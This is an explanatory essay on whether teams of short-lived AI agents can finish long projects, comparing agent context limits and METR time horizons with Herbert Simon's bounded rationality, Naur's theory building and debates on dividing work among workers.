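# What human organizations reveal about scaling AI agents to long-horizon tasks

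## How people with limited minds finish long projects, and why it matters for AI

Navies, firms and laboratories regularly complete projects that no single person could finish. In 1923, the naval official Oswyn Murray described how a British battleship was designed after the First World War. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, later used his account in his work on organizations. The heads of the navy stated what speed, range, guns and armor they wanted. Naval constructors turned these wishes into outline plans with sizes and costs. Engineers then decided where the machinery would go, and ordnance specialists did the same for the guns and magazines. No one involved was an expert in all of these subjects.

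Three things made this possible. Division of labor gave each specialist a part of the ship small enough to master. The design moved between offices through handoffs, in which one worker passes unfinished work to another, usually with a written or spoken summary. Records, here mostly drawings and specifications, let people look up earlier decisions they had taken no part in.

AI models have a limit that looks similar to the human one. They can take only so much text into account at once, and they become less reliable as their tasks get longer. The same three devices might help them. Research on how these devices help people goes back to the 1940s.

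### Bounded rationality

Simon called this human limit bounded rationality, and he came to the idea while puzzling over a playground budget. In 1934–35 he studied public recreation in Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon recalled that the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the program's aims and did not seem to be competing for territory. Yet they argued constantly over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics books, they should have moved money between the two until the last dollar brought the same benefit in each. They could not do this because nobody had a measure of what a dollar bought in either activity, and because they pictured a playground differently, one as a patch of green in a gray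 city and the other as a place where children play under adult guidance.

Classical economic theory assumes a decision-maker who knows every option, can work out the consequences of each and can rank them all on one consistent scale. Simon replaced this person with someone who has to search for options, foresees consequences poorly and has no such scale. People like this can make a decision manageable by settling for an option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing, or by replacing an abstract goal with a concrete subgoal whose achievement they can observe. They can also divide the decision among specialists and coordinate the work through communication and authority. Simon concluded that we can only understand large organizations as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute".

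Simon had set out the core of this view three decades earlier in *Administrative Behavior* (1997; first edition 1947). He observes that a major doesn't fight the battle himself but probably affects the outcome more than any one machine gunner, because the major decides where the gunner will stand and what the objective will be. Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, quotes Simon's argument that if rationality had no limits, "administrative theory would be barren", since the only instruction needed would be to choose whatever serves the goal best. But rationality is limited, and the limits depend partly on a person's surroundings. Administrators can therefore arrange those surroundings so that someone with ordinary knowledge and attention gets close to the choice that the organization's goals call for.

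The means are what Simon called decision premises, the facts and goals that a person takes as given when deciding. In one of his examples, a park foreman chooses among cutting grass, planting, maintaining roads and cleaning up. Legislation and social custom supply the standards of appearance and cleanliness, so the foreman does not have to work out what a park is for. The foreman also starts with a budget, known work methods and unit costs, which leaves a problem small enough for one person to think through. Simon and the political scientist James March developed the idea further in *Organizations* (1958). Its chapter on cognitive limits covers the division of work, communication and "performance programs", which are standing routines that a familiar situation sets off. *Artificial Organisations* (2026), a paper on AI systems that builds on their book, sums up the human limits as constrained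 attention, limited memory and finite computing capacity.

Dividing a problem also has a drawback. People who work on one part tend to see everything in terms of that part. In 1958 Simon and DeWitt Dearborn examined how executives interpreted the same business case. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization.

*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) objects to Simon's reading of the battleship case. Simon thought the planning procedure drew on every kind of expertise without interference from the lines of authority. The paper finds this hard to reconcile with British anti-submarine work in the Second World War, when Frederick Lindemann, the government's scientific adviser, obstructed Patrick Blackett's efforts to make that work more scientific. It sees organizations as rational in places but rarely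 coherent as a whole. The objection doesn't refute the claim that organizations can do what individuals cannot, since navies did build battleships. But it does suggest that Simon's account is better at explaining why people need to divide work than at explaining when the division will succeed.

Simon (1989) argued in *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning* that all learning in an organization happens in individual heads and that most of the organization's memory stays there, with only a little in written procedures or computers. He therefore called staff turnover "a great enemy of long-term organizational memory". When someone leaves, the organization keeps only what that person taught others or stored where a successor can find it. The loss may be large, since by Simon's rough estimate a world-class expert holds some 50,000 familiar units of knowledge, which nobody acquires in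 less than ten years.

Habits of working together may last better than knowledge does. Simon described an experiment with two groups of five people. In training, one group sends all its messages through a leader, while members of the other talk only to their two neighbors in a ring. The experimenter then opens every channel and swaps members between the groups, one pair at a time, until everyone has switched. Simon predicted that each group would keep its original communication pattern. He believed somebody had run the experiment but could not find the reference, so his prediction is best treated as a hypothesis.

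He also thought software could partly remedy turnover. Expert systems, programs that capture what a human specialist knows, were built partly to protect an organization's memory when specialists leave. The AI systems of the 2020s have something like a turnover problem too.

### Agents and their context windows

An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a shell (a program that takes typed commands). Most of these models are large language models, which take in text and produce text. A model cannot open a file or run a command by itself. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, does that. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and connects the agents when there are several.

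The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. Its size is fixed and measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) lists what has to fit in the window: the task description, relevant background, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and any intermediate results. The model can use only what is in the window and what it learned in training. People also have limited attention, but they manage it as they work by reading selectively and stopping when they have enough information.

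Long tasks fill the context window because every command, output and failed attempt adds text. *MarkovSim* (2026), which reviews agent systems for computer simulation, reports that if nothing manages this text, the work stops once the window is full, and its quality drops well before that. In one system for finite element analysis, a method for computing how structures behave under load, repeated trial and error filled the window until the model lost track of its constraints and risked changing the simulation's parameters arbitrarily.

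An obvious response is to use more agents. A multi-agent system is several agents working on one task, with or without a lead agent that assigns the work. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) describes one arrangement in which an orchestrator takes the request and passes parts of it to worker agents, such as a planner, a retriever and a verifier. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats division of labor as a central principle of such systems.

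Adding agents, however, does not necessarily reduce the amount of text each one has to read. Some of the simulation systems in *MarkovSim* work as a group chat, where a manager broadcasts every message to every agent. The agents have different jobs, but they all read the same growing conversation. Other systems split the work into stages and give each stage to an agent with its own context. This is closer to what Simon had in mind, because each agent faces a smaller problem.

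When a task outgrows one agent's context window, the scaffold can delete or compress the older text, or start a fresh agent. The fresh agent may run on the same model and have the same general skills, but it knows nothing about the job beyond the summary, notes and files its predecessor left, much like a new employee whose predecessor has already gone. Compression is a milder version of this, since the agent continues with only part of its own history. One simulation agent, for example, sees only its three best earlier attempts and one failed attempt. An agent may be replaced many times in one project, whereas an employee might be replaced every few years.

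Several authors explicitly link AI agents to Simon's work on bounded rationality. *Artificial Organisations* calls the limits of agents "directly analogous" to bounded rationality and infers that designers who want reliable groups of agents should work on the organization's structure instead of its members' training. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's idea to a single agent, which has to decide how much computation, money and human attention to spend on a choice before making it. Xian and colleagues also see many parallels but maintain that multi-agent systems are fundamentally different from human organizations. The inference in *Artificial Organisations* seems too quick, because two kinds of worker can have the same limit and need different remedies for it.

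### What a time horizon measures

To test whether organization extends what agents can do, we need a measure of what an agent can do alone. The most widely used one comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%.

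Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They timed skilled professionals on tasks that ranged from picking out a shell script among four file names, which takes three seconds, to an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times. They then ran each agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

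*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50%. The horizons in the 2025 paper were four to six times shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%.

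Despite its name, a time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run or how long it takes to finish them. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

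The figure also depends on the choice of tasks and people. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the project. A METR researcher who worked on the original paper warns against giving an agent every task shorter than its horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. By May 2026 METR was labeling all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks.

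The comparison with organizations depends heavily on what METR counts as a single task. A thousand one-hour math problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR means work like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. By definition, then, the measure leaves out the work that is easiest to share. It also leaves out teamwork, because the tasks are self-contained, whereas METR notes that most months-long human tasks require collaboration. No task in the suite involves an exchange with a person, so the measure does not show whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager or with none at all.

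### Four points of dispute

A long-horizon task has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person days, months or years. The central question is whether a team of agents can finish such a task when each agent is reliable only on much shorter ones. Human organizations do something similar when they finish projects that take thousands of years of work, more than any one employee could do. Whether this is a good precedent for agents depends on four things.

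One question is how far long projects can be divided. The park foreman can do his job without redoing the city's budget, but the person debugging METR's complex system needs to know about everything that came before. Real projects contain both kinds of work. If most of the work is like the debugging, splitting the project will produce few short tasks that can be done without knowing the earlier work.

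Even when work can be divided, workers still have to hand it over to one another. Simon's remarks on turnover suggest that much of what a worker knows is never written down, though they don't show how much of it a successor needs. Losing a little knowledge at each handoff might be tolerable over ten handoffs but ruinous over a thousand.

A project with thousands of steps also has thousands of places to go wrong, and later steps may build on a mistake before anyone notices it. Organizations employ reviewers and testers for this reason. Agents can check each other's work too, but two agents that run on the same model may miss the same mistakes.

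The last dispute is about how far agents resemble employees. Nearly everything known about organizations comes from studying people, who learn on the job and remember last year's project. Developers can copy an agent and start each copy from the same notes, which no employer can do with staff. It is not obvious whether these differences make agents easier or harder to organize.

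## The case that organized short-lived agents can finish projects of any length

Nobody has to work on a long project from start to finish. The specialists who designed the British battleship each did a limited job and passed it on. If most long projects work this way, agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might be enough to finish a twenty-year project, provided there are plenty of them and somebody divides the work well. The oldest argument for this is a calculation by Simon.

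### Simon's two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose customers keep phoning them. Each watch has about 1,000 parts. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds units of ten parts that hold together by themselves, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, only the unit he is working on falls apart, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

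Suppose the chance of an interruption is *p* = 1% for each part added. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and the probability of that is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. Hora needs unbroken runs of only ten parts, and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. He has to complete 111 runs per watch (100 small units, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but nine attempts in ten succeed. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. An exact calculation gives about half of that. The expected number of parts a watchmaker has to pick up before he completes a unit of *n* parts is

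((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *p*

This comes to 10.6 for a unit of ten, about 1,170 for Hora's whole watch, and about 2.3 million for Tempus's. Simon's figure is too high because he in effect counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most of those attempts succeed and take ten.

The way the work grows matters much more than the factor of two. A watch with twice as many parts would take Hora roughly twice as long to build, but Tempus more than 20,000 times as long. The same reasoning supports dividing long tasks among short-lived agents if we replace the phone with whatever stops an agent, such as a full context window or an error it can't recover from.

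Simon also applied the story to problem solving, where a partial result that the solver can recognize as progress plays the role of Hora's unit. His example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief trying combinations blindly would need fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average drops to about 500, because the thief can solve one dial at a time.

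Simon warned readers not to take his numerical estimate seriously, and the story depends on some convenient conditions. Hora's units are stable, so he never has to change a finished one because of what he builds next. He also has a design that somebody worked out beforehand, showing which ten parts belong together and how the units fit, and the arithmetic leaves out that work. Interruptions are impossible to miss because the watch falls apart in the watchmaker's hands. The story doesn't cover errors that go unnoticed, such as a badly fitted gear.

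Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts can be treated separately for a while. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each split by thin partitions into cubicles. Within hours the cubicles in one room reach about the same temperature, almost regardless of the other rooms. The rooms take days to even out, and predicting that slower change requires only each room's average temperature. A project built like this would suit short-lived agents, because each could work on one component and know only a summary of the rest. Simon thought that such systems were common in nature and that organizations resembled them, since most employees deal mainly with a few colleagues. But who employees deal with doesn't tell us how often the work itself has this structure.

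### Experts with a time limit

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023), AI researcher Richard Ngo applied a similar idea to AI progress. He proposed comparing AI systems with people who have limited time, instead of asking whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system is a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* for the task. The system itself has no time limit. A 1-second AGI would have to beat experts at answering trivia questions and spotting ungrammatical sentences, and a 1-hour AGI at taking exams and writing short articles. A 1-day AGI would also have to be better at negotiating business deals, and a 1-month AGI at supervising large projects or writing an operating system. This is a more demanding standard than METR's time horizon, which is based mostly on software tasks.

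Ngo's scale ends at one year, where the system would have to beat experts at "basically everything". He acknowledges that some projects take people much longer, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but holds that they almost always break into subtasks that people can do without the full picture, even if having it often helps. He makes this claim in passing and doesn't argue for it. In 2026, teams of agents wrote a formal proof of the theorem, in which a computer can check every line (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). However, mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents, like Hora, had a design to work from.

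Ngo defines a (*t*, *n*)-AGI as a system that beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. The optimistic view is that many copies of a *t*-AGI, properly organized, can match a group of people who have far longer than *t*. Ngo's definitions don't imply that. He considers staying coherent over long periods very difficult for both people and AI. One reader replied that some things take people more than a year for another reason, which is that they have to become experts first.

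### Cotra's argument from decomposability

The most developed version of the argument comes from Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66), and it had solved 14 of the 19 METR software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours and wondered whether the idea of a time horizon starts to break down at such lengths.

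Her reason is that tasks of different lengths divide differently. A one-hour task, such as finding out why a test fails, hardly divides at all. Having one colleague read the error message and another change the code wouldn't work, because the right next step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they depend on each other. Whoever writes the game logic needs to know something about the graphics, so the fastest way is probably for one programmer to do it all in a day.

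Dividing the work begins to help when a project takes a month. The team can track what remains with a design document and a list of tickets, and one person can build a shop's checkout pages while another builds the inventory panel. Projects that take several years of work nearly always have milestones and a team. Cotra concludes that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Very few tasks seem to her to be year-long in the way that fixing a simple bug is hour-long, though a mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture may be an exception. She suspects that most large software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

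If an extreme version of this is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks, or two weeks of full-time work, should be able to keep making progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would spend their time deciding how to split up the current goal, and other agents would each carry out a piece. They would all keep records good enough that no agent needed a lasting understanding of the whole project.

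Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has built a system on nearly this plan. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes planner agents that split a goal into pieces and worker agents that complete them. Planners never write code, so their context windows don't fill with detail. Each worker can use its whole window for one narrow job because it never plans. A single agent would have to keep track of the goal, its place in the plan and the details at once. Lin thinks this is why single agents drift on long tasks, and suspects that the system benefits more from saving context than from running many agents at the same time.

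Cotra thinks the extreme version probably won't fully work. People on a project gain a lot from an intuitive sense of the bigger picture, and tickets capture only some of it. She also suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without this sense to carry it out might itself take two months. She hasn't measured this, but if she is right, the argument could fail at the planning step. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, more than four times the horizon she assumes for her agents, so no single agent could be relied on to make the plan.

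The difficulty goes away if planning can be divided too. One planner could cut the project into a few large blocks and leave the details of each to other planners, much as the heads of the navy left the outline plans to the constructors. But suppose that dividing a project cleanly always requires one planner who understands all of it, and always takes about a third as long as the project. Larger projects would then need agents with longer horizons, and neither an 8-hour nor an 80-hour horizon would be enough for projects of any length.

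Cotra still expects the approach to work surprisingly well for many software projects. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more documentation and tracking than any human team would tolerate. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made the same argument with a lower threshold, guessing that most tasks would divide into eight-hour pieces. Cotra's browser game is consistent with that guess: its parts are hard to separate, but the whole game takes eight hours and can be treated as one piece. Neither has evidence for a particular number. Both also reason from projects that people have managed to organize, which may divide unusually well because people could not have finished them otherwise. If the argument is right, the time one person would need is a poor measure of how hard a large project is. For that reason, Cotra's colleague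 Tom Cunningham proposed looking at the calendar time a large team would need.

### Tests and notes

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports giving his own agent scaffold two software engineering (SWE) projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance. The agents then completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code quality was low.

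His explanation resembles Simon's example of the clicking safe. An agent can write a set of tests and then keep working on whatever fails them. It may make poor decisions, but they seldom ruin the project because it can notice the damage and try again. In principle, an agent that is good enough at recovering from its mistakes could finish a project of any length. This works only where checking takes little effort and the project needs few new ideas. When Greenblatt asked for improvements to something people had already optimized well, he got between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly because the AI was bad at finding ideas and choosing among them.

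One reply to Greenblatt was that a huge team of people who each know little about these projects could also complete them, so they don't show that agents have a horizon of years. Someone with a few days could pick a failing test, look up how the original program behaves, fix that one thing and run the tests again. On this reading, the agents needed a horizon of perhaps a few days and a project made up of such steps. That makes the result less impressive as a measure of a single agent, but it directly supports the argument from decomposability.

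Greenblatt broadly agreed and turned the idea into a definition. An AI has a decomposed horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team in which each person works for one week before a replacement takes over. He capped the team's total labor at about 100 times what the task would normally take. Without a cap, a team could make up for almost any loss at the handoffs by adding more people, and we would learn little from the comparison.

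He added that agents may soon be especially good at working like this, perhaps better than people. They might write better notes for other copies of themselves, and need less information to work out the state of a project. He thinks they are already extremely good, compared with people, at taking in a complicated situation if someone has written it down reasonably clearly. This is his impression from using them, and he gives no measurements. There is some reason to believe it. Simon thought that most of an organization's memory stays in its employees' heads, whereas nearly everything an agent has learned about a job is already text in its context window. The agent could save all of it, but a successor that had to read everything would start with a full window, so the hard part is choosing what to pass on.

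### The premises

For a team of short-lived agents to finish a project of any length, all of these have to be true:

1. Nearly all of the work comes apart into pieces that fit within one agent's horizon. This includes the planning, and it includes fitting the pieces together at the end. A single indivisible piece that takes a year can hold up everything that depends on it.

2. The agents can find a good division before they have done the work, or can correct a bad one cheaply. Hora got his design for nothing.

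3. Agents finish pieces of the required length reliably, and on the kind of work that the project consists of. On METR's tasks they are getting close. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's latest evaluations in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the newest models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That puts 80 hours one doubling away, though Cotra asked for agents that do such tasks consistently. A critic of these extrapolations, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at an 80% success rate the best models managed about 27 hours on benchmark tasks in September. His comparison with data from inside OpenAI and Google implies only about 12 and 9 minutes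 on the companies' real work. The gap is smaller when he compares the same models, but it is still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

4. Someone notices when a piece is wrong before other agents build on it. If a project has 100 pieces and agents get each one right 80% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is about 2 in 10 billion. If a perfect verifier sends back every bad piece, the same agents need only 125 attempts on average. That assumes a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is doubtful, since an agent may fail the same task every time, as GPT-5 often did.

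5. Written records carry enough of what one agent knew for the next to continue, even after hundreds of handoffs.

6. The cost of coordination doesn't outgrow the work, as it could if every agent had to follow what all the others were doing.

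## The case that a long project is more than a set of short tasks

Someone who finishes one part of a project usually learns more about the rest of it. Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded the startup behind Google Docs, thinks that large projects depend on this knowledge and that short-lived agents would lose it. He argued this in 2025 on his blog, Second Thoughts, first in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* and then in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*.

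When Newman writes one part of a program, he may learn something about the existing code or find a handy way to test it. He may also develop a slight doubt about the plan. One doubt changes nothing, but together with twenty others from other parts of the project, it may lead him to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent writes the part and then loses its memory, the doubt is lost.

The agent could leave notes, but a vague doubt is harder to write down than a testing trick, because the agent has no reason yet to think it important. Somebody would also have to read twenty such notes and see that they suggest the same problem. If Newman is right, keeping Cursor's planner agents away from the code also keeps them from the experience that would show them what is wrong with their plans.

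### Writely and Scalyr

Newman's evidence comes from two projects of his own. In 2005 he and two friends spent four months, or about one person-year, on Writely, the first version of what became Google Docs. Newman wrote the server that stored the documents, while his friends built the toolbar and the web page that tied everything together. Some of the work was hard, such as merging edits that several people made to a document at once, but they could easily keep the entire system in their heads. They fixed problems as they came up and didn't worry about the long-term effects of their decisions.

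Scalyr, which Newman founded in 2011, took dozens of engineers ten years, or roughly 100 person-years. Its product analyzed huge volumes of logs, the records programs keep of their activity, so that customers could find faults in complex web applications. Newman is sure that he couldn't have built it in 2005. The system ran on thousands of servers, and fixing faults one at a time would have overwhelmed the team. Engineers had to review a month of problems, spot a pattern and find a single safe change that eliminated a whole category. They also had to find out why an apparently minor change had slowed the system down. To do that, they had to choose what to record, because recording everything would have produced more data than they could handle.

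Midway through, Scalyr's largest customer left and the company struggled to find new ones. After months of discussion, the team decided that its real advantage was processing data quickly and cheaply, a minor detail of the original idea. The team then spent several years building on that advantage, work that nobody could have planned in 2011.

Newman thinks that longer projects call for new skills. With two months instead of one, for instance, it may make sense to spend the first two weeks prototyping several designs. An unpublished forecast that he reviewed held instead that once an AI can break down tasks, plan and correct its mistakes, it can move quickly to longer tasks by applying the same skills repeatedly. Newman also expects the new skills to be hard to train. Developers let a model attempt a task and adjust the model after each success or failure, which yields roughly one bit of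 information per attempt. Learning this way is slow if each attempt takes a month, though agents usually need less time than people do.

One engineer's memories of two projects are thin evidence, and the projects differ in more than size. Scalyr's engineers ran a live service for paying customers, whereas Newman's account of Writely stops at the first release. Some of the new skills may come from keeping a system running rather than from its scale. Dozens of engineers also divided Scalyr's work among themselves, and nothing in the story suggests that each of them needed to understand the whole project. But it does support the claim that a few people needed years of familiarity with the project to decide what the others should do. That is still a problem for Cotra's proposal, in which the managers are also agents.

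A reader who does research on language models replied that projects in his field are shorter. He said that most take three or four months, major ones rarely take more than nine, and even the longest are easy to break up. Newman could be right about large software products but wrong about AI research.

### What a team knows about its program

Forty years earlier, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made a more radical argument in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He held that programmers mainly produce a theory in their own heads, and that the program and its documentation are secondary. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle: someone who has a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to, and why the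 code looks the way it does. When someone asks for a new feature, the programmer can see which existing feature it resembles and therefore where it belongs.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A gave them the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. Even with this help, group B proposed patches in several major cases that made no use of what the existing structure offered and would have destroyed its simplicity. Members of group A saw the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible,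 but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep running, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can make it intelligently. Newcomers can acquire the theory by working closely with people who have it, much as they would learn a musical instrument. Naur thought that rebuilding it from documents alone was "strictly impossible", and that a new team would do better to discard the code and solve the problem afresh. He also thought that a theory has no inherent division into parts, and that managers were wrong to treat programmers as easy to replace. If Naur was right, this is a serious problem for agents, because a team whose members disappear every few hours or days is constantly breaking up.

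But the compiler example doesn't quite support Naur's conclusion. Group A's documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked, so the knowledge had been written down but group B hadn't absorbed it. The same is true of his other example, a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. Programmers on site regularly got into difficulties because they had misunderstood the existing documentation, and the producer's programmers, who had worked on the system for years, easily resolved them.

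Naur relied on a philosophical argument for the stronger claim, that nobody could express the theory even in principle. Changing a program well requires seeing how a new demand resembles an old one, and he thought people cannot reduce such resemblances to rules, just as they cannot reduce the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. This is a good argument against trying to pass on the theory as a set of rules, but it has less force when the reader learns resemblances from examples, as language models do.

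People who design tools for coding agents have drawn different lessons from Naur. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) observes that, on his view, a model cannot learn the theory and the programmer has to carry all of it. The paper instead builds on literate programming, which has programmers write code and explanation together and treats good prose as a highly effective way to convey a theory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses Naur's view. Agents retain nothing between sessions, so the theory has to be stored outside them, mainly in the code, where a machine can also run and check it. This explains why agents need the theory to be in the code, but it doesn't establish whether all of it can be put there.

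A person who stays with the project could hold the theory while agents are replaced. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this will happen by itself. In its experiment, 54 computer science students built a website. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot and had to write the code themselves. The agent made students more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of their own code.

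### Work that a stranger could take over

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks only some long tasks suit short-lived workers. Suppose an employer replaces Alice, who has worked on a project for months, with Bob, a capable newcomer. On some tasks, Bob could carry on smoothly after a short talk with Alice and a look at her notes, and Byrnes expects agents to manage tasks like these. Other tasks involve many ideas specific to the project, such as the odd constraints of its software and what depends on what, and each idea makes sense only in light of the others. Bob would need weeks or months to get used to them.

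According to Byrnes, models are better than people at taking in an unfamiliar situation during the first few minutes, but people keep getting more familiar with it. A model's weights, the numbers set in training, don't change while it works, so everything it finds out has to go into the context window. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that notes cannot make up for this. No system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the job that the same person might do as an expert at 35, after twenty years in the field.

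Byrnes imagines training a model on text that contains nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and then putting textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that the model could not solve tricky problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires knowing what a matrix is. A model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and he thinks there are too few layers to build up all these concepts. The model can write notes to itself, but he expects that on the next pass it would understand them no better than it understood the textbooks.

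One reader objected that the notes would help. If the model works out what a matrix is and writes a good explanation, later passes can start from there instead of repeating the work, and training could teach models to write explanations that they can use well. Byrnes answered that this only makes the textbook longer. Nobody had run the experiment, so both were arguing from how the models are built. *Prosaic Continual Learning* takes a more optimistic view of notes because newer models use them more successfully, although one model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up a note where it was irrelevant.

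Byrnes leaves open whether developers will find a way to update a model's weights on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a sharp disagreement about this. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of such a method was a major bottleneck, while Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Linear algebra is also an extreme case, since few software projects require a new branch of mathematics. Byrnes himself thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks just by recombining ideas they already knew. An old codebase may have many unique quirks, but none of them need be as deep a concept as an eigenvector. His argument is therefore strongest for projects that have to invent their own concepts, and it's less clear how far it applies to ordinary large projects.

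### Dividing the work as the hard part

AI alignment researchers have argued for years over problem factorization, which means dividing a hard problem into pieces that separate workers can solve. In one proposal, a person (or an AI imitating one) answers a question by passing parts of it to assistants, who pass parts to their own assistants, without limit. Each has only a short time to think. A critic who had worked at several startups saw this as an infinitely large bureaucracy. He suspected that only people who had never worked at a company with more than a dozen employees could expect it to work.

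He accepted that some problems divide well, as on assembly lines. But he thought this isn't true of problems in general, and that one piece nobody can split without missing something crucial is enough to ruin the result. Even dividing work between two people can make the result worse. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better one than the two of them together.

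An engineer on his side of the argument said that ten people can design a more complex hardware device than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the same material. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, which someone who knows only about lasers won't think of. He was certain that a project would collapse if a hundred people, each working a tenth as long, replaced those ten.

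The best reply was that bureaucracies fail partly for reasons that don't apply to copies of one model. Employees have their own interests, which copies need not have. Also, once developers have worked out a good procedure for sharing work, every copy can follow it, whereas a firm has to teach its procedures to each employee. The critic accepted the point about procedures, but thought that it should then be central to such proposals and that researchers should test it on people. He was less impressed by the point about interests, because the startups of about twenty people where he had worked had plenty of coordination problems even though nearly everyone wanted the company to succeed.

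This dispute was mostly about workers who have minutes rather than days. An agent that can do a week's work can learn about both the laser and the algorithm, so the criticism applies to it only when a problem takes more than a week's work.

### Three different claims

These writers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. They make at least three claims, any of which could be true even if the others were false.

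One argument is that nobody can specify the parts of a project in advance, because doing the work changes what the parts should be. Scalyr's change of direction is an example. The argument would be weaker if teams regularly finished new projects of a year or more using a division of work they had fixed at the start. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) reports a success of this kind on a very small scale, in which a coding agent built from a 926-word specification wrote a correct new version of itself from the same specification. But coding agents already existed, so the specification described a familiar kind of program. The argument would also matter less if plans were easy to revise. Newman's twenty doubts do no harm if the workers report them and a planner acts on them.

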